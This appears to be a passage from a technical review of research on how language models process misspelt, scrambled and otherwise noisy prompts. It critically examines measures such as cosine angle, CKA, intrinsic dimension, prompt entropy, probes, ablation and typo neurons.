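Removing context hardly affected the reconstruction score. For lightly scrambled words, the score was almost the same at every level of context and dropped slightly only when all the surrounding words were removed. The 3-billion-parameter model did not use context more when words were fully scrambled. Wang and colleagues conclude that models recover scrambled words mainly from their letters, whereas human readers rely more on context when the letters are not enough. Kaplan and colleagues found something similar for split words. When they left out the 100 tokens before the split word, the model recovered only slightly fewer words.

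These results may understate the role of context, because the hidden state at the damaged word contains nothing about the words after it. If those later words help the model work out the damaged one, the effect can appear only at later positions, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

Long words also need little context to identify when scrambled. Hardly any other English word could be the source of "relatinioshp", but "form" and "from" share the same first, last and inner letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that words that become identical when scrambled were relatively rare in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and often appeared in contexts that made their meaning clear. BERT, which reads the words on both sides, could use the context to tell them apart.

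Typos may require context more often than this kind of scrambling does. "Austrlia", for example, could mean Austria or Australia. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, report that the attention heads that help correct typos draw widely on the context, as do certain neurons in the middle layers.

### Form-sensitive heads and the largest model

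Wang and colleagues also measured, in each layer, the total attention weight from a word's last token to all of that word's tokens, including itself. This total increased with the amount of scrambling in every layer of all three models. The pattern stayed much the same in the 3-billion-parameter model when they removed the context.

Part of the increase may come from scrambled words having more tokens. For an intact word, the total includes only the weight that its single token gives to itself, while for a scrambled word it includes the weight on all of the word's tokens. If heavier scrambling splits a word into more pieces, the total could rise even if the heads gave each piece as much weight as before. Comparing words with the same number of tokens would remove this effect.

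The weight was concentrated in particular heads, which the researchers call form-sensitive. In the smallest model, three heads in the last layer focused on the word's own tokens at every level of scrambling, and two in the first layer did so whenever the word was scrambled. Heavier scrambling brought in more heads, but those already active stayed largely the same. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether the model needs that head to recognise the word. Researchers would have to test that by switching the head off or replacing its output.

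The scores of heavily scrambled words fell in the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter model but kept rising through the last layer in the two smaller models. The larger model's attention to the word's own tokens was low for much of the second half of the network and rose sharply in the highest layers, but the score did not recover. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model treats a badly scrambled word as an unrelated word rather than matching it to the original.

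The decline could also occur because the last layers shift towards predicting the next token. After "relationship", the model may predict "with" or "between", while after an unrecognisable string it may predict a comma or a correction. The hidden states would then differ because the predictions differ, even if an earlier layer had identified the word. A decline in the last layers is therefore weak evidence that the larger model understands scrambled words less well.

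All these results come from one family of models and one kind of noise, applied to long English words that are common enough to have their own token. The results may differ for short words, rare words, names, and words in languages that express more of their grammar through word endings.

### A typo and the tokens after it

David and colleagues compared the hidden states of clean and noisy prompts, both at the damaged word and after it. They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, in different places in the prompt. They then compared the states at four depths in each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). At the typo, the clean and noisy states were 43 to 56 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.56. The angle did not steadily shrink or grow with depth, and the length of the vector hardly changed.

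About ten tokens after the typo, the angle had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size, or roughly 7 degrees if it started at 50. Two typos close together had a larger combined effect from the start. When they were 15 or 25 tokens apart, the angle jumped again at the second typo and then settled at nearly twice the level for one typo.

The shrinking difference between hidden states at later tokens doesn't have to mean that the model repaired the word. Each later token starts from the same vector in both prompts, and only attention heads can carry a trace of the typo to it. That trace might fade just as quickly if the model ignored the damaged word, or even after an edit that changes the question, such as replacing "France" with "Spain". Comparing typos with such edits would show whether the decay is related to recovering the meaning.

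The table shows the angle at the end of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, at the last layer. The last row compares different prompts.

| Edit | Tokens before the end | Angle at the end | Share of the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped letter | 10 | 4.7° | 14% |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 10% |
| Question mark replaced by a period | 1 | 7.9° | 23% |
| Question mark replaced by a slash | 1 | 26.4° | 76% |
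| Different prompt | – | 34.6° | 100% |

The 43 to 56 degrees at a typo and the 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts don't show that one wrong letter matters more than a change of subject, because the first was measured at the damaged word and the second at the end of the message. Every message ends with the same marker that closes the user's turn, so hidden states there are probably more alike than those at two unrelated words in the middle of a text. A fair baseline would compare unrelated words at similar positions, which the study doesn't do. The paper's discussion also places the 43 to 56 degrees at the end of the message, although they were measured at the typo.

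### Large shifts with the same meaning

David and colleagues also checked whether the models still understood what users wanted. They gave each of the three models 100 prompts in a clean version and two noisy ones. The light version had about three small edits, such as a mistyped letter or a missing question mark. The heavy version had a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model understood the noisy prompt as the same request, and whether its response was substantively the same as its response to the clean prompt.

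The judge found the same intent in 94.6% of the 594 response pairs and equivalent responses in 76.6%. Half of the prompts were ordinary requests and half were harmful. The table gives the results for the ordinary requests, in percent.

| Model | Same intent, light | Same intent, heavy | Equivalent response, light | Equivalent response, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 84 | 82 | 50 |
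| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 90 | 96 | 68 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100 | 94 | 92 | 74 |

With the harmful requests included, the share of equivalent responses ranged from 82% to 96% under light noise and from 50% to 76% under heavy noise, depending on the model and the type of request. The overall figure of 76.6% combines these two noise levels, which had quite different results. Under heavy noise, Llama gave a different response to half of the ordinary requests, although the judge rated 84% of them as understood. A response can change in depth or content even when the model understands the request, but some of these changes may be misreadings that the judge missed.

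The angle measurements and the judgements come from separate experiments, so they don't show that the prompts with the largest shifts kept their meaning. Two examples, however, include both an angle and the model's response. In the "Crance" question, the hidden state at the end of the message turned by 44.2 degrees, more than the average between unrelated prompts, and the model still answered Paris. In a longer request for a Python function to sort a list, every second word had a typo, but the hidden state at the end turned by only 30.6 degrees, and the model wrote a function with the same logic as it did without the typos.

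One typo near the end of a short question changed the final state more than many typos spread over a longer request. Part of the 44.2 degrees could reflect the reply's opening remark about the misspelling rather than doubt about the country. A classifier that read the hidden state only at the end of the message was also less accurate on prompts with typos, although the models usually still understood the requests.

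An angle also doesn't show which part of the vector has changed. Suppose that a hidden state is (1, 2, 2) and that the answer depends only on whether the first number is positive. If noise turns it into (1, −2, 2), the angle is 84 degrees and the answer stays the same. If noise turns it into (−1, 2, 2), the angle is only 39 degrees, but the answer changes. In a real model, a typo could greatly change the numbers that encode spelling but barely change those that identify the country.

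In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested whether similarity at the last position of the prompt separates right answers from wrong ones. They first trained small models without feed-forward networks on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then damaged some of the numbers. When the larger of these models still predicted the right number, the similarity between its clean and noisy states stayed around 0.95. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Unlike the test of the reconstruction score, this one controlled for noise level. Among sequences with the same amount of damage, similarity separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 80 to 95.

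The result was much less clear in five ordinary language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On questions about a passage, when the researchers deleted or replaced words, the hidden states for wrong answers moved away from the clean prompt's states in the later layers. But with scrambled letters or added irrelevant sentences, and more generally on multiple-choice tests, the states for wrong answers were often about as close to the clean ones as the states for right answers were.

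Multiple-choice tests may be especially difficult for this method because the model is about to write a single letter in either case, and the hidden states that lead to "B" and "C" could be very similar. Some errors may also be unrelated to noise. If a model gets a question wrong even when the prompt is clean, adding noise might barely change its hidden state, but the answer would still count as a failure. High similarity at the end of a prompt can mean that the model has recovered the question, that it was wrong from the start, or that the small remaining difference decides the answer.

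## Comparing the whole prompt: CKA, intrinsic dimension and prompt entropy

Comparing hidden states at a single word can miss what noise does to the rest of the prompt. Researchers can instead treat the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer as a cloud of points and summarise the cloud in one number. The main options are centered kernel alignment (CKA), intrinsic dimension and prompt entropy. Most of the experiments on them use small models and running text, such as Wikipedia articles. Because there is no question to answer in this text, the results show how much noise disturbs a model's processing, but not whether the model understands a question.

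### Six kinds of noise

Chan and colleagues measured what noise does to a model's output as well as to its hidden states. They took 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and added six kinds of noise to each. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

They measured the output in two ways. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token. Output divergence is the number of edits needed to turn the model's output for the clean passage into its output for the noisy one, divided by the length of the longer output. The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2, which had a loss of 3.92 on clean text. (The losses appear to use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

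| Noise | Loss, 30% | Loss, 50% | Output divergence, 30% | Output divergence, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 7.21 | 6.73 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | 7.19 | 6.96 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | 10.24 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Random words | 7.38 | 8.56 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 5.43 | 6.07 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | 6.93 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

As random character noise increased from 30% to 50%, the loss fell but the output moved further from the original. Typos had the same effect. The text can't have become easier to understand, so the likely cause is the tokenizer. It splits heavily damaged words into single characters, and a random character is one of fewer than a hundred possibilities, while a random token is one of about 50,000. The loss per token can therefore fall even if the loss for the whole passage rises. When Chan and colleagues replaced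 whole tokens, which keeps the token count the same, the loss kept rising.

At 30% noise, random tokens and random words changed the output about equally, but the loss was 8.57 for tokens and 7.38 for words. Random tokens include symbols and word fragments, which are very unlikely in the middle of a sentence. If the loss counts the inserted tokens, some of the gap reflects how unlikely they are rather than how badly they disrupt the model's other predictions. Calculating the loss only on the unchanged tokens would separate these two effects.

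Output divergence has a different weakness. It counts edits, so a harmless rewording can score as high as a change of meaning.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA measures whether the tokens of a prompt keep the same relations to each other after noise. It starts by subtracting the average hidden state from every token's hidden state. Then it takes each pair of tokens, multiplies the matching numbers in their vectors and adds up the products. This gives one table of pairwise similarities for the clean prompt and another for the noisy prompt, and CKA compares the two:

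CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² × √Σ L_ij²)

Here K_ij is the entry for tokens i and j in the clean table, L_ij is the matching entry in the noisy table, and the sums run over all pairs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

CKA can be high even when the cosine similarity at every word is low. If noise applied the same 90-degree rotation to all the hidden states, the cosine similarity at each word would be 0, but CKA would be 1 because the states would keep the same relations to each other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) chose this property in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* because they wanted to compare separately trained networks, in which the same position in a vector can stand for different things. But a clean and a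 noisy prompt go through the same model, whose later layers respond to particular directions, so a rotation could change what those layers compute without changing CKA.

CKA also needs a baseline. Each hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers, and Chan and colleagues compared 128 tokens at a time. Two unrelated sets of 128 random vectors of that size would have a CKA of about 0.86. Real hidden states are far from random, so their baseline would be different, but the researchers don't report one. A few very large numbers can also dominate the score, so before calculating CKA, the researchers removed the five positions in the vectors that varied most across the clean text.

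### When noise changes the number of tokens

Kornblith and colleagues define CKA for two sets of hidden states that come from the same examples in the same order. Typos break this condition when they split words, because every later word moves to a new position. Chan and colleagues cut both versions of the prompt to 128 tokens, which makes the two sets the same size but doesn't line up the words.

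Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and four words have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1. A typo splits the first word into two tokens, both with the value 1. The list is now 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, and cutting it to four tokens leaves 1, 1, 1, −1. CKA with the original list falls from 1 to 0.33, although no word's value has changed.

In GPT-2, random characters and keyboard typos produced the lowest CKA. Chan and colleagues warn that these scores reflect both real changes in the hidden states and shifted token positions. The same applies to random words and synonyms, which can also change the number of tokens. Replacing "France" with "Spain" changes the question but keeps every other word in place, so it may score higher than a harmless typo near the start of the prompt, which can shift almost all the words.

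Only random token replacement and shuffling always kept the number of tokens the same. CKA stayed fairly high under shuffling, but shuffling affects one continuous stretch, and the hidden states before that stretch can't change. If the stretch covers 30% of the passage and is placed at random, about 35% of the tokens come before it on average. Random replacements are scattered through the passage, so far fewer tokens come before the first one.

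Researchers could avoid the alignment problem by comparing hidden states only at the last token of each word, as the studies of scrambled and split words did. They could also average each prompt's hidden states into one vector and calculate CKA across many prompts, so that each row of the table stands for the same prompt in both versions.

### Intrinsic dimension

A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers specify any position on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. Each hidden state of a prompt is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the hidden states may likewise vary in far fewer ways.

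Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate this from each point's two nearest neighbours. In a cloud with many dimensions, the number of neighbours grows quickly with distance, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first. In a cloud with few dimensions, the gap is larger. The version that Chan and colleagues use is:

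d = N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

Here N is the number of points, r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and the sum runs over all points. The estimate is about 2 if the second neighbour is typically 1.65 times as far away as the first, and about 10 if it is typically 1.11 times as far away. Facco and colleagues' method gave 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet. The method assumes that the points are about equally dense out to the second neighbour, and the estimate can change with the number of points.

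In GPT-2, heavy character noise and typos lowered the estimate in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other noise. The variety of tokens may explain both results. Broken words produce many copies of the same few characters, and copies of a token have similar hidden states in early layers. The nearest neighbour is then unusually close, which makes the ratio large and the estimate low. Random tokens come from the whole vocabulary and have the opposite effect. If this explanation is right, the early-layer results are weak evidence of how well the model recovers the meaning.

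Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) studied larger models, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They used 2,244 texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens, and a related method that can also include more distant neighbours. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling the tokens raised the peak. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, replacing just 10% of the words with random ones raised the estimate, which typically stopped rising once 40% to 60% of the words were random.

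Shuffling can have the opposite effect on intrinsic dimension when the points come from different prompts. Earlier studies used only the last token of each prompt and found a lower dimension for shuffled text. A reported rise or fall can therefore be interpreted only if the reader knows whether the points are tokens in one prompt or prompts in a collection.

Viswanathan and colleagues also found that texts with a higher average negative log-likelihood had a higher intrinsic dimension in all four models they tested. In the last layer, part of this link comes from how a model turns hidden states into probabilities. In their simplified example, D tokens share the probability and every way of dividing it is equally likely. For large D, the expected token entropy is about ln D − 0.42, so it grows as more tokens become possible. A rise in intrinsic dimension may therefore mean only that the text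 is harder to predict, as misspelt text usually is.

The method is also hard to apply to ordinary questions because they are short. "What is the capital of France?" has about seven tokens, and Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates reliable for prompts of about 500 tokens or more.

### Which model is more robust?

Whether GPT-2 or Qwen2.5 handles noise better depends on the measure. On clean text, the GPT-2 models' average loss was 0.59 higher than the Qwen2.5 models'. With 30% random tokens, GPT-2's loss rose by 0.86 less than Qwen2.5's, which makes GPT-2 look more robust. But output divergence was almost the same for both families, and intrinsic dimension changed more in GPT-2. Under shuffling, GPT-2's loss rose more than Qwen2.5's, and its output changed more.

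The families also use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Chan and colleagues conclude that the results don't support a single ranking.

### Where the attention goes

Chan and colleagues also measured how widely each attention head in the smallest GPT-2 spreads its weights. They calculated the entropy of the weights at each position and divided it by the highest value possible there, so an even spread scores 1. This measure is separate from token entropy.

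They then checked whether the effect of 30% noise depended on what a head normally does. Some heads attend mainly to the previous token. Others, called induction heads, help continue repeated phrases. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and "Marie" appears again, an induction head attends to "Curie".

The more a head behaved like an induction head, the more its attention tended to spread out under noise. The correlation was positive for all six kinds of noise, from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffling. For previous-token heads it was negative, from −0.20 for synonyms to −0.67 for shuffling. This makes sense because noise can destroy the repeated phrases that induction heads rely on, but there is always a previous token to attend to.

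The pattern varied considerably between layers, and the correlations don't show that changes in attention caused the changes in output. The same study investigates causation separately with activation patching, which copies internal values from a clean run into a noisy one.

### Choosing the worst replacement

Random noise shows how much damage a typical edit does, but some edits do much more. To find them, Chan and colleagues used a method based on HotFlip, which chooses replacement tokens that increase the model's loss. Their method picks positions at random and lists the 50 most promising replacements using the gradient, which measures how small changes to a token's embedding would affect the loss. It then tries each replacement and keeps the one that raises the loss most, if any does. For comparison, the researchers put random tokens in the same positions.

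At 30% noise, the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 11.03 with chosen tokens and 8.52 with random ones. Its output divergence was 0.64 with chosen tokens and 0.57 with random ones. Chosen tokens also led to a lower CKA and a larger increase in intrinsic dimension. Loss and output divergence were higher for chosen tokens in all six models, at both 5% and 30% noise.

The higher loss is expected because the method selects for it. The other differences are more informative because the method doesn't select for them, and the CKA comparison is fair because both versions keep every token in its position. Two prompts with the same noise rate, damaged in the same places, can therefore disturb a model to quite different degrees. But the method isn't designed to preserve meaning, so the most damaging replacement in a question might change the question's meaning.

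### Prompt entropy

Prompt entropy measures how evenly the hidden states of a prompt spread over different directions. The calculation first finds the direction in which they extend most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. For each direction j, λ_j is the total of the squared distances that the hidden states extend along it. Dividing by the sum over all directions gives shares that add up to one, and these go into the usual entropy formula:

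S = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j, where p_j = λ_j / Σ λ_k

If two tokens have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), each direction has half of the total and the prompt entropy is 1 bit. If both are (1, 0), it is zero. Token entropy has a similar name and formula, but it is calculated from the probabilities of possible next tokens rather than the shares of each direction. A model can therefore give one next token nearly all the probability while the prompt entropy is high.

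In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how prompt entropy responds to extreme prompts in Pythia 410M, an open language model. An earlier version, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports using 1,000 prompts, all from Wikipedia. In one test, the researchers replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so words such as "salivary" and "NaCl" appeared in a sentence about gold dollars. Prompt entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers. In another test, they replaced tokens with others from the same prompt, producing text such as "Mint records Mint Mint Mint gold dollars". This lowered prompt entropy sharply in the middle layers.

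Skean and colleagues conclude that early layers are especially sensitive to noise, deeper layers are more robust to it, and middle layers discard repetition. But the early layers could be sensitive simply because random tokens are more varied than the words of an ordinary sentence, and these layers are closest to the original token vectors.

Both tests kept the number of tokens the same, but typos often change it. Longer prompts have a higher total entropy, so a misspelt prompt could score higher just because it has more tokens. Entropy can also vary among clean prompts. For a set of medical prompts, the entropies in some middle layers formed two clusters, which Skean and colleagues could not explain by length, complexity or overlap with the training data. The safest comparison is therefore between clean and noisy versions of the same prompt with the same number of tokens.

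### One token can dominate

A single hidden state with a much larger norm than the others can make prompt entropy low, even when the others are varied. If the two tokens in the earlier example have the hidden states (10, 0) and (0, 1), the states are still perpendicular, but the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that something similar happens in the middle layers of many models, including Pythia 410M. The hidden state at the first position, usually a marker for the start of the text, suddenly becomes enormous. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other hidden states. The researchers proved a result which implies that the largest share of the total is at least:

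p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

If the first hidden state is 100 times as long as each of 127 others, the largest share is at least 98.7%. Prompt entropy is then close to zero, almost regardless of the other tokens.

To test whether growth of the first hidden state causes the drop in prompt entropy in the middle layers, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked that growth. In Llama 3 8B, they removed the feed-forward network's contribution to that position in the first layer. Prompt entropy, scaled by its maximum, then stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M, the growth happens in several stages, and the drop disappeared only when they blocked all the stages.

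This makes the apparent robustness of Pythia's deeper layers hard to interpret. Random tokens may change the other hidden states a lot without changing the measure much, because it mostly reflects the first hidden state. The measure still responds to the rest of the prompt, since repetition lowered it in the middle layers. Recalculating it without the first position would show how much of the difference between early and deeper layers remains.

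## Probes, ablation and patching: is the signal used?

Finding a trace of the right question in a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it. The hidden states of a prompt may well reveal how many words it has, for example, but that number has no bearing on the capital of France. Researchers use different methods to find out what hidden states contain and what affects the answer:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property of the input or the answer from hidden states. For example, a probe might learn to tell from the hidden state at "Austrlia" whether the user meant Australia or Austria.
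- Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what it contributed. For example, researchers could set the output of one attention head to zero and check whether the model still answers "Canberra".
- Activation patching means copying an internal value from a run on the clean prompt into a run on the noisy one. If a model misreads "Austrlia" as Austria, researchers could copy in the hidden state from the correctly spelt "Australia" and check whether the answer changes from "Vienna" to "Canberra".

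Most of the probes below use logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ w_i h_i + b)))

Here h_i are the numbers in the hidden state, p is the estimated probability that the property is present, and training sets the weights w_i and the constant b. The weights belong to the probe, not the model, so a probe can succeed by using numbers that the model's later layers don't use. Ablation and patching change the model's computation, so they can test whether the answer depends on a particular part of it.

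### Picking out the useful passage

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, trained probes to separate useful passages from distracting ones. In one test, the model had to use attributes such as brand, colour and material to find an item among 13 passages, only one of which contained the answer. In the hardest version, the other 12 matched that passage on four of its five attributes, and Llama 3 8B answered 7% of the questions correctly.

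The researchers then paired each passage with the question and ran each pair through the model's early layers, up to layer 13 of 32. A probe scored the last hidden state of each pair, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30%, or about four of the 13 passages. The useful passage was among them 99% of the time. When the model answered from only these passages, its accuracy rose from 7% to 68%.

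The probe had an easier task than the model, so this result may not show that the model has information it doesn't use. The probe scored hidden states from one passage at a time and only had to place the right passage in the top four. The model had to choose among all 13 in a single prompt, where its hidden states may not separate the passages nearly as well.

Two other models could also identify the useful passage when the researchers simply asked them about each passage in turn. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89% and Mistral 7B 90% when answering from the passages they chose, compared with 79% and 78% when answering from those selected using the probe. Llama 3 8B scored only 20% when answering from its own choices.

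To check how much of the probe's success came from the trained model, Jin and colleagues replaced Llama 3's weights with random ones, keeping only the table of token vectors. The probe's F1 score, which reflects both missed passages and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.60 on the item test and from 0.91 to 0.71 on Natural Questions. The trained layers therefore matter, although the token vectors alone account for part of the score.

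They also tried leaving out the question, and the share of useful passages in the top 30% fell from 96–100% to 25–36% across the three tests, which is about chance. When they moved the question in front of the passage instead, the share was still 70–98%. The probe therefore depends on how the passage relates to the question, which makes this better evidence about comprehension than a probe that only recognises odd text.

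Removing distracting passages didn't always help. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B scored 37.8 with all the passages and 37.3 with only those the probe selected, although the probe kept the useful passage 96% of the time.

### Neurons for ambiguous questions

A misspelling such as "Austrlia" can make a question ambiguous. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for signs of ambiguity in the hidden states of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. Their questions were ambiguous because of missing details rather than typos. For example, the clear version of "Who was the president in 1989?" added "in Russia".

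For each question, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens at layer 14. They trained each probe on 800 questions and tested it on 2,000 others. Accuracy was between 91% and 97%, depending on the model and the set of questions.

Most of the signal came from very few positions in the hidden state, which Zhang and colleagues call neurons. They added random noise to the positions with the largest probe weights, and accuracy dropped sharply when they disturbed just one position in Mistral and Gemma, or three in Llama. The same positions had the largest weights for both sets of questions, and new probes that used only these positions did almost as well as the originals.

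The researchers tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by using steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model runs. The vector pointed from clear questions towards ambiguous ones that the model had declined to answer or asked the user to clarify. They applied it to 500 ambiguous questions that the model normally answered directly. The table shows the percentage of times the model declined or asked for clarification after steering.

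| Questions | Positions changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | One (three in Llama) | 18.0 | 52.0 | 13.2 |
| AmbigQA | 100 | 38.4 | 58.2 | 28.8 |
| AmbigQA | All | 68.8 | 62.8 | 53.6 |
| SituatedQA | One (three in Llama) | 23.8 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
| SituatedQA | 100 | 35.4 | 74.0 | 17.6 |
| SituatedQA | All | 73.6 | 93.2 | 56.8 |

Steering the same few positions in the opposite direction made the models answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had declined, whereas the original direction changed at most about 7% of those refusals, so the effect can't be just disruption. But the vector came from questions that differed both in ambiguity and in how the model responded. The neurons may therefore influence whether a model answers without representing that a question has two readings.

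For Mistral 7B, question length could also explain the probe's accuracy much more simply, because clear versions contain an extra detail and are usually longer. The one neuron that mattered in Mistral is number 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that values at this position are often thousands of times larger than the typical value in the same hidden state. These large values occur at only a few tokens, such as the first one, and stay nearly the same whatever the text. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* also finds that they lead to nearly constant hidden states.

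Suppose one token has a value M at this position and the other tokens contribute almost nothing. The average over a question of T tokens is then about M / T. If M is 300, the average is about 33 for a question of nine tokens and 27 for one of eleven. A probe could therefore distinguish the longer, clearer question from the shorter one without detecting ambiguity.

This requires the number of tokens with enormous values to stay roughly constant, which seems likely. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that when a prompt to Mistral 7B begins with a start-of-text marker, the marker gets the enormous value and the first period in the text no longer has one. Both studies used earlier releases of Mistral 7B than Zhang and colleagues did, though Sun and colleagues found that the positions largely survive further training. Sun and colleagues also found enormous values in Llama 3 8B, and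 it would be easy to check whether these sit at the three positions that mattered in that model.

Zhang and colleagues tested their small probes on 1,000 mostly clear questions from TriviaQA, and the probes classified 89% to 98% of them as clear. This result rules out question length as the explanation only if the TriviaQA questions were as short as the ambiguous ones. A more direct test would lengthen the ambiguous questions with words that don't clarify them, until they had as many tokens as the clear versions. Probes for noisy prompts need the same precaution, because typos usually add tokens.

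The enormous values also show that a model can depend on numbers that carry almost no information about the prompt. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69%. Ablation can therefore show that a part is necessary without showing that it carries information about the question.

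### Difficult questions

A probe that predicts wrong answers may only be detecting hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The questions were logic puzzles without added noise, each of which gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

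Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 75.8. Predicting this from the probabilities of the model's own tokens gave an AUROC of 51.5, barely better than chance.

The advantage shrank when Kirin accounted for difficulty. On 1,164 new puzzles, the comparison included six facts about each puzzle, such as its length and number of steps. These facts and the token probabilities together gave an AUROC of 68.1, and the hidden states alone gave 68.3. Combining all three gave 73.4. The gain of about five points from adding the hidden states has a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 10.9, so they may have added nothing across questions.

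Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle removes difficulty as a factor. In 73 such pairs, the probe gave the right response the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the token probabilities and puzzle facts. The hidden states therefore contain information about something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did as well, at 75%.

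Much of this signal may reflect how soon a response reaches its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually reached its answer sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in only 52% of the others. On school mathematics problems, it chose correctly in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance. Kirin didn't establish that the model uses the signal, and steering the model along directions taken from probes failed to improve its answers.

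With noisy prompts, the amount of damage could mislead researchers in the same way as difficulty. Heavily damaged questions produce more errors, so a probe could predict errors just by detecting misspelt text. The probe should at least do better than a baseline that includes the number of damaged words and the prompt length. Kirin's comparison within a question suggests a stricter test, in which researchers sample several answers to the same noisy prompt and check whether the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

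### Typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues used ablation to look for the parts of a model that handle typos. They tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to name the word that fits a dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions for which a model gave the correct word the highest probability, so accuracy without typos was 100%.

The researchers then inserted a random letter or digit into the word in each definition that most affected the model's prediction. This might turn "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer could split into "you" and "neg". To separate the effect of the wrong letter from the effect of the split, they also gave the model the correct spelling split into the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung".

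In this study, a neuron is one of the numbers computed inside a feed-forward network, not a position in the hidden state. Each neuron gets a score:

Δ = s_typo − max(s_clean, s_split)

Here s_typo, s_clean and s_split are the neuron's average activations for the misspelt, normal and split versions, measured at the important word and the answer. If the averages are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.8, the score is 0.2, because the neuron responds almost as strongly to a split word with no typo. Without the split version, the score would be 1.5.

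The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. For Gemma 2, they identified these neurons from 100 definitions, then set the neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 4,900 other definitions. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Typos, nothing off | Clean, random neurons off | Typos, random neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off | Typos, typo neurons off |
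|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86 | 98 | 87 | 84 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 | 91 | 61 | 73 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90 | 97 | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 99 | 93 | 83 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92 | 99 | 91 | 84 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 98 | 92 | 86 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 99 | 96 | 93 | 85 |

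In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. If the neurons only repaired typos, clean accuracy should hardly have changed. Only three of the ten models, all of them Qwen models, lost more accuracy on misspelt text than on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

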